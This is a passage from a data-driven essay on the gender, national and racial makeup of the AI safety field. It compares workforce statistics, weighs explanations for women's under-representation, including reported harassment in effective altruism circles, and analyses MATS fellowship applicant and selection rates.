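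Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics on AI, includes a dataset of people who have produced AI papers, models or other public work. In 2025, women made up 27.7% of these authors and inventors in the United States and 27.4% in the United Kingdom. Among the 21 countries covered, the share ranged from 17.5% in Japan to 32.3% in Saudi Arabia. The share has barely changed in almost all of these countries since 2010, although the number of people working on AI has grown greatly.

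Women's share of AI doctorates depends heavily on what counts as an AI degree. Stanford HAI reports that in 2024 women earned 31% of American doctorates in fields related to AI software and 24% of those in fields related to AI hardware. Both categories are very broad, and the software group, with about 6,000 doctorates a year, includes applied mathematics and ordinary programming. The National Science Foundation, which surveys new doctorate holders, counted only 295 research doctorates in artificial intelligence itself that year. Women earned 51 of them, or 17.3%, according to WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026).

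According to data from LinkedIn members' profiles, reported in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026), women were 26% of new hires into AI roles in the United States in 2025 and half of new hires into other occupations. The job title closest to alignment research is "member of technical staff", which AI labs often use for people who combine research with engineering. Women were 18% of the people hired under that title, and its median advertised pay in 2026 was $223,000. About half of data annotators were women, and the median advertised pay for that job was $51,000. Counting annotators as AI workers would therefore make the industry look much more balanced than its research teams are.

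LinkedIn also compared about 15,000 companies in 27 countries. Women held 27% of AI roles at AI companies (those where at least a tenth of jobs are explicitly AI-related) and 31% at other companies, according to the trade magazine Carrier Management (2026). At AI companies, women held 29% of entry-level AI jobs but only 13% of executive AI roles, the journalist Josie Cox writes in The Persistent.

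| Group | Place and year | Women | Men per woman | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates, AI software fields | US, 2024 | 31% | 2.2 | Stanford HAI |
| AI authors and inventors | US, 2025 | 27.7% | 2.6 | Stanford HAI |
| AI roles at AI companies | 27 countries | 27% | 2.7 | Carrier Management |
| New hires, all AI roles | US, 2025 | 26% | 2.8 | Axios |
| New hires, "member of technical staff" | US, 2025 | 18% | 4.6 | Axios |
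| Doctorates, artificial intelligence only | US, 2024 | 17.3% | 4.8 | WomenTech Network |

The share of women falls as the groups get narrower and their work gets closer to research at an AI lab. Every group in the table is still at least 17% women, compared with about 9% of AE Studio's alignment sample. A random sample of the same size from America's AI authors and inventors would have included about 32 women instead of 12, a difference too large for chance to explain. A random sample of AI doctorate recipients would have included about 20, and 12 or fewer would occur about 3% of the time.

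However, the share of women in alignment looks ordinary next to the 10.4% in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* and an older UNESCO estimate that women make up 12% of AI researchers worldwide. Authors and inventors are also a loose comparison group, since many of them apply AI to healthcare and biology, where women may be better represented than in machine learning itself. Technical alignment research probably had a somewhat smaller share of women in 2024 than comparable technical work in AI, perhaps half as large, but a sample with a dozen women is too small to establish the size of the gap.

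The trend in the AI workforce is also disputed. Women's share of LinkedIn members who list AI engineering skills rose from 23.5% in 2018 to 29.4% in 2025, according to the World Economic Forum (2025), while their share of authors and inventors stayed flat. Members list their own skills, so part of the rise may reflect how women describe themselves. In "member of technical staff" roles, the technical jobs most like alignment research, women's share fell from 23% in 2021 to 19% by May 2026, according to WomenTech Network.

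LinkedIn's data put women at 34.3% of American AI professionals in 2025, well above their 26% share of new hires. If both figures used the same definition of AI work, and new hires made up a fifth of the workforce, a year of hiring at that rate would lower women's share of the workforce by less than two percentage points. A field can therefore become more male for years before the change is obvious in a head count of its staff.

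### Country and race

The EA Survey is the best proxy for where AI safety workers live, though a weak one. In 2024, 34% of its respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom and 32% in the rest of Europe. London had the most respondents of any city (6.7%), followed by the San Francisco Bay Area (5.7%) and Washington (3.8%), but most respondents lived outside the major hubs. AI safety staff are probably more concentrated than EA Survey respondents because they have to live near their employers. AE Studio also asked alignment researchers about geography but made little use of the answers in its write-up.

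Britain is far more prominent in effective altruism than in AI. The survey had 2.5 American residents for every British one, while Stanford HAI counts 6.4 American AI authors and inventors for every British one. India is more prominent in AI than in effective altruism. It has about 50,000 AI authors and inventors, more than Britain and second only to the United States in a dataset that leaves out China. But all low- and middle-income countries made up about 7% of the survey's respondents, and India, China, Brazil and the Philippines together accounted for only half of those.

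Country of residence doesn't fully show where people come from. In the survey, a third of UK residents had come from another country, compared with 62% of Swiss residents and only 12% of US residents. People who earn AI doctorates in the United States are a much more international group. Stanford HAI reports that 55% of those who earned a US doctorate in a software-related field in 2024 were not US residents.

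Effective altruism differs most from the pool of people with AI training in its racial makeup. Three-quarters of the EA Survey's respondents in 2024 were white and 10% were Asian. Among graduates in AI software fields in the United States, including foreign students, Asian students are heavily over-represented compared with graduates in general. White students are under-represented at every level below the doctorate, and Black and Hispanic students are under-represented at all levels. Geography explains part of the difference, since nearly half of the survey's respondents live in Europe or Britain, where most people are white. The survey also uses American racial categories, which fit other countries badly. But location does not explain why so few respondents come from India or China, two of the largest sources of AI researchers.

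## Competing explanations for the imbalance

Women are scarce throughout AI and probably scarcer in alignment. Most popular explanations account better for the overall shortage in AI than for the additional shortage in alignment.

Four explanations come up repeatedly. The community may have recruited from groups that were already mostly male. Women may be less interested in the work. Men in the community may treat women badly enough to drive them out. The community's networks and habits of argument may favour people who resemble its founders. All four could be true at once, but they differ in whether the community would lose women before they apply, during selection or after they join.

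### Recruitment pools

In April 2009, when LessWrong was two months old, Yudkowsky asked in his essay *Of Gender and Rationality* why so few rationalists were women. He first proposed that rationalists might come mainly from the "atheist/libertarian/technophile cluster", which was mostly male for reasons unrelated to rationality. He allowed that this might be the entire explanation, but his next comment, "Uh huh. Sure.", suggests he doubted it.

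The case for the innocent answer is simple arithmetic. Women's share of recruits is an average of their shares in the places recruits come from:

share of women among recruits = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Each *w* is the fraction of recruits from one source, and each *p* is the share of women in that source. If 80% of recruits come from computing, where 20% of people are women, and the rest come from fields where 50% are women, then 26% of recruits will be women even if everyone treats women and men the same. Taking 40% of recruits from the balanced fields would raise the figure to 32%, even if the share of women in computing stayed the same.

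Bakker and Bos ran a workshop on effective altruism's gender gap in 2022 and published a summary. One reader commented that it was "virtually impossible for the gender ratio to change" as long as the movement drew on a few male-dominated fields, and included a diagram of the idea.

If women made up at least 17% of every source of alignment researchers, as they did among recipients of American AI doctorates in 2024, the mix of sources alone could not bring their share down to the 9% in AE Studio's alignment sample. It could bring the share close to 9% if alignment recruited mainly from LessWrong's users, about 12% of whom are women, or from AI researchers like those in the survey where women were 10.4%. Recruitment from LessWrong would still leave unexplained why so few of its users are women, since anyone can read the site.

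The recruitment pool also poorly explains the racial makeup of effective altruism if that pool is people with AI training, because Asian people make up a much smaller share of effective altruists than of American AI graduates. The readership of Astral Codex Ten, which is mostly white, is a closer match.

Another reader of Bakker and Bos's post denied that recruitment was the problem. This reader wrote that as many women as men came for the first time to effective altruism events in London between 2016 and 2018, but women were much less likely to keep coming. A third reader replied that the men and women might have studied different subjects. In that case, a difference in background could be mistaken for a difference in how welcome people felt.

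Having cast doubt on the innocent answer, Yudkowsky listed nine other possible causes:

1. LessWrong has too much disagreement, which annoys women more than men.
2. LessWrong has the right amount of disagreement, or too little, but it still puts more women off.
3. Male writers attract male readers through some difference of style that is hard to pin down.
4. Culture teaches girls that logic and argument are unfeminine.
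5. Women are innately less drawn to deliberate reasoning, on average.
6. Culture encourages boys more than girls to make themselves stronger, and better reasoning is one way to do so.
7. Men are innately more attracted to strange ideas that carry high risks and promise high rewards.
8. IQ varies more among men, so men outnumber women at the very top of the range.
9. Women are more numerous than they appear, because they comment less or choose usernames that don't reveal their gender.

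Yudkowsky offered remedies for most of these but gave little evidence, and admitted to "speculating blindly" about the first. His remedies included asking trusted women whether the men were doing anything irritating, encouraging women to write introductions to the subject, and recruiting from groups that already had a good balance.

The May 2009 LessWrong survey is evidence against the idea that the community seemed so male mainly because women in it went unnoticed. Respondents stated their own gender, so usernames could not disguise it, and only 3% were women. But women who read without commenting may also have skipped the survey, and Yudkowsky had noticed that meetups were less male than the comment threads.

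### Interest in things and people

Whether upbringing or biology is responsible for the imbalance matters for several of Yudkowsky's suggestions. Psychologists have studied this question mostly by looking at which jobs interest people. Su and Rounds (2015) argue in *All STEM fields are not created equal* that women are scarce in some areas of science and engineering because the work involves things rather than people.

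Psychologists express the size of such a difference as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary. In an earlier analysis of 503,188 people, Su and colleagues found a difference of *d* = 0.93 between men and women on a scale from interest in things to interest in people. If scores follow a bell curve, the average man leans further towards things than 82% of women.

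Men's average interest in things is 0.93 standard deviations higher than women's. A job that attracts only people whose interest in things exceeds some threshold would therefore attract more men than women, and the men's share would grow as the threshold rose. This assumes that there are as many men as women and that interests vary by the same amount within each sex.

| Men above the threshold | Women above the threshold | Women's share of everyone above it |
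|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.6% | 26% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 18% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 12% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 9% |

The first row is close to women's share of American AI authors and inventors, and the last matches the share in AE Studio's alignment sample. Interests could therefore explain both figures if alignment attracted people with an even stronger preference for things than AI in general does. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it is not obviously true, because alignment is partly about what people want. Real jobs also have no sharp cutoff for interest, and people choose them for many other reasons.

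Treder cites a survey of American high school students that found a similar pattern. More than twice as many boys as girls thought computer science was a "good" or "very good" choice of degree, but four times as many thought it was "very good".

Su and Rounds later compared fields, using questionnaire data on about 433,000 people. Men's lead in interest was largest in engineering, where *d* ranged from 0.83 to 1.21. Women were more interested in the social sciences (*d* = −0.33) and medical services (*d* = −0.40). Women's share of a field was lower where men's lead in interest was larger, but it was unrelated to how much mathematical ability the field required. This is evidence against the idea that women are scarce because IQ varies more among men, since the most mathematical fields should then have the fewest women.

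The main objection is that interests have causes too. A girl who sees no women in engineering may lose interest in it, so a match between women's interests and the number of women in a field doesn't show which came first. Su and Rounds also describe a theory by Eccles and colleagues, in which girls learn to value helping people and then choose jobs that seem to let them do it. On that theory, how a field presents itself could change who applies.

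Interest in particular jobs has changed. Stoet and Geary (2022), in *Sex differences in adolescents' occupational aspirations*, point out that none of the girls in two American studies, from 1914 and 1935, wanted to become a doctor. Girls now express more interest in medicine than boys do. But the broader sex difference in preference for working with people or things has been stable. In 1918, about 12 boys for every girl wanted to work with engines, and about 12 girls for every boy wanted to teach.

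Stoet and Geary's data cover 473,260 teenagers in 80 countries and regions, who said what job they expected to have at about 30. In every country and region, more boys than girls expected a job working with things, and more girls than boys expected one working with people. The differences were larger in countries where women had more political and economic power, the opposite of what one would expect if inequality caused them. Stoet and Geary argue that such countries are richer, so teenagers there can follow their interests instead of worrying about a secure income.

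Comparing countries at a single moment is a weak test, because rich and poor countries differ in many ways besides women's power. Following the same countries over time is a better test. *Do women's empowerment and self-expression values change adolescents' gendered occupational expectations?* (2023) does this for 26 European countries and finds evidence against Stoet and Geary's pattern. Earlier research on changes over time was sparse and mixed. One study found that aspirations had become more gender-typical in more developed countries, while another found that country characteristics had no effect on aspirations in science and engineering.

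*Linking gender differences with gender equality* (2023), a review of the wider literature, found few studies of job interests. In one of them, gender differences in musical and persuasive interests were smaller in more gender-equal countries, but differences in scientific and clerical interests were not. Stoet and Geary acknowledge that researchers have reached no consensus on what causes the differences.

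The origin of people's interests makes little difference to a fellowship choosing among adults, because fewer women would apply either way, but it matters more to anyone who hopes to change the ratio within a generation. Whatever the origin, women should be scarcer in technical alignment than in AI policy, and those who apply should do about as well as men.

Treder offered a more speculative version of the interest explanation in 2009. A study at the University of Montreal had found that women were better than men at reading emotions in faces. Autism is more common in men, often makes emotions harder to recognise, and can come with attention to detail that is useful in engineering and computing. Treder wondered whether these differences helped explain the shortage of women among futurists. He also worried that some transhumanist leaders might not understand emotions well, and said he wouldn't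 enjoy living in a future designed by such men.

His readers were not persuaded. One, who had grown up with three learning disabilities, thought the study reflected a cultural stereotype and that what transhumanist leaders really failed to understand was power, history and inequality. Another suggested that women avoid computing because it changes too fast for anyone who wants to take a few years off to raise children. A third argued that women are less free to show emotion. She had seen men throw tantrums at work without consequences, but she got into trouble for showing even slight displeasure.

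The conjecture assumes that people who read faces badly are more likely to become futurists, but the Montreal study measured only how well people read faces. The comment about career breaks is easier to test, because it implies that women leave around the age when people have children. Most alignment researchers are too young for this to explain much of the current ratio.

### Conduct and climate

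In 2023, TIME reported that seven women connected to effective altruism had alleged misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault, much of it in the San Francisco Bay Area. The magazine interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. It checked the women's accounts against documents from the time and with people they had told soon afterwards.

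The women argued that the movement itself was partly to blame. Its members often worked, lived and slept together, while a small number of people, mostly men, controlled jobs and funding. Several women said that men with influence over careers used the popularity of polyamory, or openly having several partners, to draw younger women into relationships they were uncomfortable with. One alleged that an influential man who steered students towards jobs made a sexual remark to her when she arrived for an interview.

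Several also said that the community's reaction was as upsetting as the misconduct. One woman wrote on the EA Forum that the movement's culture was hostile to women. Some commenters replied that her post was bigoted against polyamorous people, or that it would "pollute the epistemic environment", and she took it down.

CEA's head of community well-being at the time told TIME that harassment had occurred but questioned whether the movement was responsible, since sexual misconduct happens throughout society and some of the accused had only loose ties to effective altruism. After the article appeared, CEA said it had already barred some of the men from its events and had not known about several of the other cases.

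Other reports make similar claims about AI circles. *Silicon Valley's OBSESSION with the AI APOCALYPSE* (Huet, 2023), a Bloomberg Businessweek article, described a woman who heard stories of misconduct by leading rationalist men. When she asked about the stories, her peers dismissed the misconduct as minor compared with the threat of an AI catastrophe. In Salon (2024), an AI researcher described "a coercive climate that normalizes recklessness and crossing boundaries". She said that when she raised such problems, three researchers at leading AI companies debated in a shared document whether she was mentally ill.

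The most detailed first-person account is by an alignment researcher who writes as Lucretia and was one of the women who spoke to TIME. She believes that abuse, and retaliation after she reported harm, "needlessly encumbered" her career. She blames large gaps in wealth and power between established researchers and newcomers, shared houses where people both live and network, and drug use at parties. She says immigrants are especially vulnerable because some men threaten their visas to keep them quiet. She has since found a welcoming AI research community in another city and still wants to work on alignment. Similar moves by other women would reduce the number of women in the Bay Area community without reducing the number in the field.

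A former CEA employee later wrote publicly that an external investigator had found that a colleague sexually harassed her and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. She had already resigned. CEA's chief executive apologised publicly and said the organisation had made substantial mistakes. This is much stronger evidence than an untested allegation, and it shows that a woman left her job because of how her employer handled harassment.

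These reports show that some women had serious experiences and that some left jobs or places as a result. They can't show how common such experiences are, because many other women probably never spoke to a journalist, and adding up the reported cases would count some women more than once. TIME, Bloomberg Businessweek and Salon all interviewed at least one of the same women.

Complaint figures don't show how common misconduct is. CEA's well-being head told TIME that she had handled about 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. Twenty complaints could come from 25 incidents or from 200, depending on what share was reported. An organisation that makes reporting easier may receive more complaints even if behaviour improves.

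Asking people inside and outside the community the same question avoids some of these problems. Scott Alexander's *SSC Survey Results* (2018) reports on harassment among 8,077 readers of Slate Star Codex. Of the women, 21% said someone had sexually harassed or assaulted them at work. The figure was 12% among 212 women in science, technology and other typically male fields, and 25% among 161 women in more balanced ones. Alexander had predicted the opposite in writing before analysing the data.

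Even this comparison is shaky. In other surveys, estimates of the share of women harassed at work range from 12% to 85%, largely because some surveys ask about "harassment" and others list specific behaviours. Women in different fields may also use the word differently. Fields with more harassment at work also had more outside work, so Alexander suspected that the differences came more from the people in each field than from its culture. His question also covered respondents' whole careers, so a woman who left programming after being harassed and became a lawyer would count as a harassed lawyer.

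Alexander also compared effective altruists with other readers. Among 99 women who identified as effective altruists, 18% reported harassment at work, compared with 20% of 270 other women. With samples this small, the true rate among effective altruists could plausibly be anywhere from 11 percentage points lower than among the others to seven points higher. Most of the women who identified as effective altruists had also spent most of their working lives outside the movement. Among women in California, the effective altruists reported more harassment than the others, but there were very few of them.

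Better data may exist. Catherine, a member of CEA's community health team, has said that the team began a project on the experiences of women and gender minorities in December 2022, but CEA does not appear to have published the findings. A year later, in *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment*, Moss (2023) invited effective altruists to take a separate survey, requested by the same team, on harassment and gender-related experiences. The answers could help establish how common these experiences are, although people with something to report would probably be more likely to respond.

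Alexander doubts that harassment explains the shortage of women in technology. If it did, he argues, few women would work in restaurants, shops or Hollywood. This is a good argument against harassment as the main cause across whole industries. It is less convincing for alignment, because a waitress may have no better option, while a machine learning researcher can easily find work elsewhere.

A few departures also change the gender balance more in a small field. Suppose a field has 540 men and 60 women, and bad treatment drives out three women a year who are not replaced. Women's share would fall from 10% to under 8% in five years. The same number of departures would barely change women's share of an industry with a million workers.

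The best source on ordinary workplace experience is *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace*, a pilot survey that ran from November 2023 to March 2024. Of the 1,260 AI professionals who took part, 796 completed it. Most were satisfied with their employers, but women gave more unfavourable answers than men, and people of other genders gave the most. About 19% had thought several times a year or more about leaving their employer for reasons related to diversity and inclusion, while 66% never had.

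The survey's totals imply that a little over a fifth of women and people of other genders had considered leaving this often, compared with at most 15% of men. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap was much wider for microaggressions (everyday slights such as assumptions about someone's background). More than half of women and people of other genders said they had experienced these because of belonging to an under-represented group, compared with at most 30% of men.

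Affinity groups for women, Black, Latin American and queer researchers helped to distribute the questionnaire, so the sample probably over-represents people with bad experiences. But the questionnaire asked only about a current or recent job, so it missed anyone who had left AI more than a year earlier. These biases skew the results in opposite directions by unknown amounts. Thinking about leaving an employer is also very different from leaving the field. The survey supports the claim that women in AI have worse experiences at work than men, but it did not examine safety researchers separately.

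### Networks and style

Bakker and Bos's workshop took place in November 2022 at EAGxRotterdam, an effective altruism conference. About 60 people attended, around 40 of them women. Groups of five spent 15 minutes discussing the causes of the gender gap and 15 minutes discussing remedies. Some participants had first heard of effective altruism only weeks earlier, and the organisers thought their own prompts had probably influenced the answers. The results are therefore useful as a list of hypotheses, but not as evidence for any of them.

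Several groups suspected a founder effect, in which men recruit more men and so perpetuate the imbalance. But recruiting mostly from one's own sex doesn't necessarily preserve an imbalance. Suppose a group has 90 men and 10 women, each member recruits one person, and nine in ten recruits are of the recruiter's own sex. The men recruit nine women and the women recruit nine more, so 18% of the recruits are women and the group becomes more balanced.

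For the imbalance to last, women must also know many men, as they easily can in a profession where most colleagues are men. If 95% of the men's recruits are men, and the women recruit equal numbers of each sex, just under 10% of the recruits will be women and the ratio will hardly change. Referrals can therefore preserve an imbalance that came from the recruitment pool, but they don't explain how it began.

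Participants also noticed that few women gave keynotes or held other visible positions, as critics of the Singularity Summit had in 2009. The participants suggested inviting more women to speak and publicising projects that women lead. If role models matter, organisations with senior women should attract more female applicants than similar organisations without them. But that difference could also arise because women prefer to lead the kinds of organisation that other women already wanted to join.

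Style of argument may also contribute to the imbalance. Workshop participants thought men dominated discussions, and one described a "best epistemics competition", in which people try to show how well they reason. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay had made similar complaints in 2009. One long-time reader who rarely posted found LessWrong cliquish and full of jargon, and said several people would tear apart every mistaken comment. Another recalled a book's theory that boys learn from rough play that a little teasing is harmless, while girls experience roughness mainly when they are in trouble.

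One woman, however, received more hostile comments on other forums when she posted anonymously than when people knew who she was, which suggests that people there were harsh in general and gentler with her. Harsh criticism of everyone could still put off more women than men, but asking men to treat women as they treat each other would then make the problem worse.

The main objection is that criticism is the community's purpose. A reader who had attended several programmes for women in mathematics found them all dull, and thought organisers usually attract women by diluting whatever made a programme distinctive. She preferred adding subjects in which many women are already skilled, such as understanding one's own emotions. Yudkowsky took a similar view of argument, writing that the community should fix whatever was irrational in how it argued and soften the effect of the rest.

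Other suggestions from Rotterdam concerned the content of effective altruism. Some participants thought that knowing lives depended on their decisions might make women doubt themselves more. Others said the movement made it clear how an engineer could help but not how a social scientist could. That could keep women away even if they liked the people and the goals.

Outreach at elite universities is a better explanation for the community's class and nationality imbalances than for its gender imbalance. Oxford and Harvard now admit roughly as many women as men, so recruiting there would produce a mostly male group only if organisers concentrated on subjects such as computer science, or if women were less interested or less welcome.

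Language and visa barriers also mainly affect the mix of nationalities. Nearly all of the community's forums, courses and job advertisements are in English, and many of its employers are in the Bay Area or London, where foreigners usually need a work permit. These barriers could help explain why India is so much more prominent in AI than in effective altruism, but they are an incomplete explanation because many Indian researchers already work in English. In addition, more than half of the people who earn American doctorates in AI software fields come from abroad, and these graduates have already overcome the language barrier and obtained at least a student visa.

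### What each explanation predicts

Data on who applies, who gets in and who stays can help separate these explanations, but equal pass rates would not prove that women face no barriers. If a bad reputation deters all but the most determined women, those who apply may be stronger than the average male applicant and pass more often. A lower pass rate for women would not prove bias either, since male applicants might have more experience. The predictions below therefore compare people with similar qualifications.

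| Explanation | Application | Selection | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment pools | Women's share matches their share of the fields and websites that applicants come from | Men and women pass at equal rates | Men and women from the same field stay equally long |
| Interests | Few women apply for technical work, and more apply for policy work | Men and women pass at equal rates | Men and women with similar interests stay equally long |
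| Conduct and climate | Women avoid places with a bad reputation | Women do worse where the people choosing mix work with dating, or punish complaints | Women leave sooner, especially where work, housing and dating overlap |
| Referrals and few senior women | More women apply where women recruit or lead | Women do worse where referrals count, but not on anonymous tests | Women without a senior ally leave sooner |
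| Combative argument | Women read but seldom post or apply | Women do worse in debates and interviews than on written work | Many women leave after their first few encounters |
| Language and visas | Few people of either sex apply from poorer and non-English-speaking countries | Foreign applicants receive fewer offers, or cannot accept them | Foreign staff leave when their permits run out |

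## At which stage the imbalance arises

MATS has published the best data for testing these predictions, because it recorded the gender of many applicants it rejected as well as of those it admitted. Women were a minority of its applicants in every round, and selection barely changed their share. There is much less evidence about who becomes senior in AI safety and who leaves it.

### Who applies

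MATS staff reported in 2024 that there were 4.6 men for every woman among applicants for the winter 2023–24 programme, and 2.6 among applicants for summer 2024. Women's share had therefore risen from 18% to 28% in about six months. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers the next four rounds, from 7.0 (winter 2024–25) to 10.0 (summer 2026). The totals below come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

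| Round | Completed applications | With a recorded gender | Women among those | Men per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 878 | 517 (59%) | 24% | 3.0 |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 845 (58%) | 27% | 2.6 |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 700 (54%) | 29% | 2.4 |
| 10.0 | 2,210 | 1,373 (62%) | 31% | 2.1 |

Chance would rarely produce a rise from 24% to 31% in groups this large. But about two in five applicants have no recorded gender, and they may differ from the rest. If 24% of them were women in round 7.0, as among applicants whose gender is known, then women would have to be just 13% of the 837 people with no recorded gender in round 10.0 for the overall share to have stayed at 24%. That is possible, but a real increase is more likely.

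The summer 2024 figure is less reliable. MATS left that round, 6.0, out of its analysis, saying it had collected no demographic data, but staff must have had some to calculate a ratio. They later mentioned 719 applicants from rounds 6.0 and 7.0 who had shared their gender. If that total includes the 517 from round 7.0, only about 200 of the 1,184 applicants for summer 2024 had shared theirs. The jump to 28% and the later dip to 24% may therefore partly reflect who answered.

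Women made up 31% of MATS's applicants, which is at least as high as their share of the American AI workforce, where they made up 26% of new hires and 28% of authors and inventors in 2025. This fits the idea that AI safety gets its gender ratio from the places it recruits from. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bad reputation keeps most women away, although a better reputation might have raised their share further.

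However, MATS also supports policy and governance research, which attracts more women, and it has not published separate figures for technical applicants. If a quarter of the applicants wanted to do policy work and half of those were women, women would be 25% of the technical applicants. That would still be well above the 9% in AE Studio's 2024 survey of alignment researchers.

### Who gets in

In the table below, applicants count as having passed if mentors wanted to take them on. The ranges in brackets show where the true rate could plausibly lie, given the observed rate.

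| Round | Men | Men who passed | Women | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 377 | 31, or 8.2% (5.9–11.4%) | 126 | 14, or 11.1% (6.7–17.8%) |
| 8.0 | 597 | 42, or 7.0% (5.2–9.4%) | 228 | 12, or 5.3% (3.0–9.0%) |
| 9.0 | 484 | 45, or 9.3% (7.0–12.2%) | 205 | 21, or 10.2% (6.8–15.2%) |
| 10.0 | 918 | 76, or 8.3% (6.7–10.2%) | 430 | 30, or 7.0% (4.9–9.8%) |
| All four | 2,376 | 194, or 8.2% (7.1–9.3%) | 989 | 77, or 7.8% (6.3–9.6%) |

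Women did better than men in two rounds and worse in the other two. Over all four rounds, men's pass rate was 0.4 percentage points higher. The margin of error for a difference between two rates is:

1.96 × √(0.082 × 0.918 / 2,376 + 0.078 × 0.922 / 989) ≈ 0.020

The margin of error is two percentage points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 2.4 points in men's favour to 1.6 points in women's. Women could be about a quarter less likely than men to pass, or almost a quarter more likely. The data rule out a large disadvantage for women but not a moderate one.

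Selection at MATS still does little to explain why the field has nine men for every woman. Women were 29% of the men and women in these four rounds. Even if they were a quarter less likely than men to pass, they would be 24% of those selected. The 63 people admitted in winter 2023–24 included four men for every woman, a slightly more even ratio than among the applicants, though the difference amounts to only about one extra woman.

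Seven of the 70 non-binary applicants in the four later rounds passed (10%), but one more or one fewer pass would change the rate by more than a percentage point.

Equal acceptance rates can hide unequal treatment. Suppose mentors accept 16% of strong applicants and 4% of weaker ones, whatever their gender. If a third of the men and half of the women are strong, mentors should accept 8% of the men and 10% of the women. If they accepted only 8% of the women, that would be a sign of bias against women, even though the rate for men is the same.

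Comparing equally qualified men and women would settle this, but MATS has no good measure of who is qualified. Scores on its coding test predicted admission in three rounds but did not predict how mentors later rated the fellows (MATS, 2026). Everything in the application together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the round.

The overall rate can also hide differences between stages. In round 10.0, a language model screened and scored the applications before mentors saw the best of them. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that of 2,203 applicants, 804 reached the mentors, 189 appeared on at least one mentor's ranked list and 126 received offers. None of these figures is split by gender. If the scoring favoured men and the mentors favoured women, men and women could still receive offers at equal rates.

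Offer rates differ by subject, which could create a gap between women and men without any bias. About 6.4% of people who chose empirical research received an offer, compared with 3.8% of those who chose policy and strategy. If 40% of women and 20% of men applied for policy and everyone else applied for empirical research, women's offer rate would be half a percentage point lower than men's, which is slightly more than the gap in the table.

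The outcome data vary in quality. In round 9.0, MATS counted applicants as passing if they received an offer, but in rounds 7.0 and 8.0 it used acceptance into the programme as a proxy. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* includes mentor ratings for 106 fellows from round 8.0, but the table shows only 56 people with a recorded gender passing that round, so it probably leaves out almost half of the successful applicants.

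Repeat applicants also make the true margin of error somewhat wider than two points, and MATS has not published their gender.

Pass rates also leave out people who never applied. For winter 2023–24, most mentors set demanding questions and tasks, and MATS accepted that this would discourage some promising candidates. If the tasks discouraged more women than men, the effect would appear in the applicant pool but not in the pass rates.

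MATS's racial groups are too small for the same comparison. If three people passed from a group of 40, the observed rate would be 7.5%, but the true rate could be from 3% to 20%. That range is wide enough to include both severe discrimination against the group and a strong preference for it among mentors. Combining rounds would help, but race is missing for many applicants in round 9.0. MATS says roughly half of its fellows are international, so differences between racial groups could also reflect where applicants studied or whether they could get a visa.

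### Insiders and outsiders

The explanation based on networks predicts that people who already know someone in the field will do better, and they do. In round 10.0, mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of everyone else, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*

This comparison exaggerates the value of a good referee. MATS collected references at the second stage, so people rejected at the first stage often had none. Only three of the 412 applicants without a reference were ranked, compared with 11.5% of those with two referees of any kind. People with a referee in the field have also usually worked in it, and mentors may be responding to that experience.

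Mentors also seem to favour people who have applied before. Among applicants for empirical research who reached the final stage, mentors ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers. Returning applicants were thus almost 1.8 times as likely to be ranked, although the two groups had nearly the same average score from the earlier stage (2.51 and 2.44). MATS nonetheless concludes that mentors do not see the two groups very differently, because that ratio is smaller than in the full pool. Some returning applicants may have improved in ways that the score missed, or learned what mentors look for.

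Another measure favors applicants who know the field's opinions. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes a score from 0 to 100 for how closely applicants' rankings of AI risks matched a reference ordering. According to MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*, a randomly chosen successful applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about 65% of the time. A LessWrong reader could probably guess the expected order more easily than an equally able engineer who had never visited the site.

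These advantages could hurt women without causing a detectable difference in pass rates. If 12% of men and 8% of women had a referee at an AI safety organisation, and mentors otherwise treated them alike, their ranking rates would differ by about half a percentage point, which is well within the margin of error. The disadvantage would be larger for a group in which hardly anyone had such a referee, such as graduates of universities far from the field's hubs.

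Mentors give weight to references from AI safety organisations, but there is little evidence that these references identify better researchers. In round 9.0, mentors later gave fellows with such a referee an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, and the others 7.31. With only 32 and 54 people in the two groups, this difference could easily be chance. The reference also added nothing to what reviewers' scores already predicted, according to MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* Even so, MATS's analysis recommends showing information about referees more prominently to the people who make the final selection.

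MATS does try to admit newcomers, and its *Summer 2026* tells applicants that they need no experience in AI safety. But referees matter in hiring too. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that technical organisations have too few senior people to train beginners, so they rely on their own experience of working with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's. Of the 106 former fellows whose answers MATS analysed in its 2025 survey, 21 said the programme had given them a reference from their mentor. Outsiders whom MATS rejects therefore also miss one of the main ways to gain the connections that help in hiring.

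### Who becomes senior

In winter 2023–24, MATS had 12 men for every woman among its mentors, compared with four men for every woman among the fellows they supervised. Only about two of the 23 mentors were women. A group of 23 drawn from a pool with 20% women, the same share as among the fellows, would include two or fewer women about 13% of the time, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

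MATS has since recruited many more mentors but does not seem to have published their genders. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 57 mentors, chosen from 115 applicants, and there were 100 in summer 2026. Most current mentors were not in the group that had the 12-to-one ratio, so that figure is a poor guide to the current ratio.

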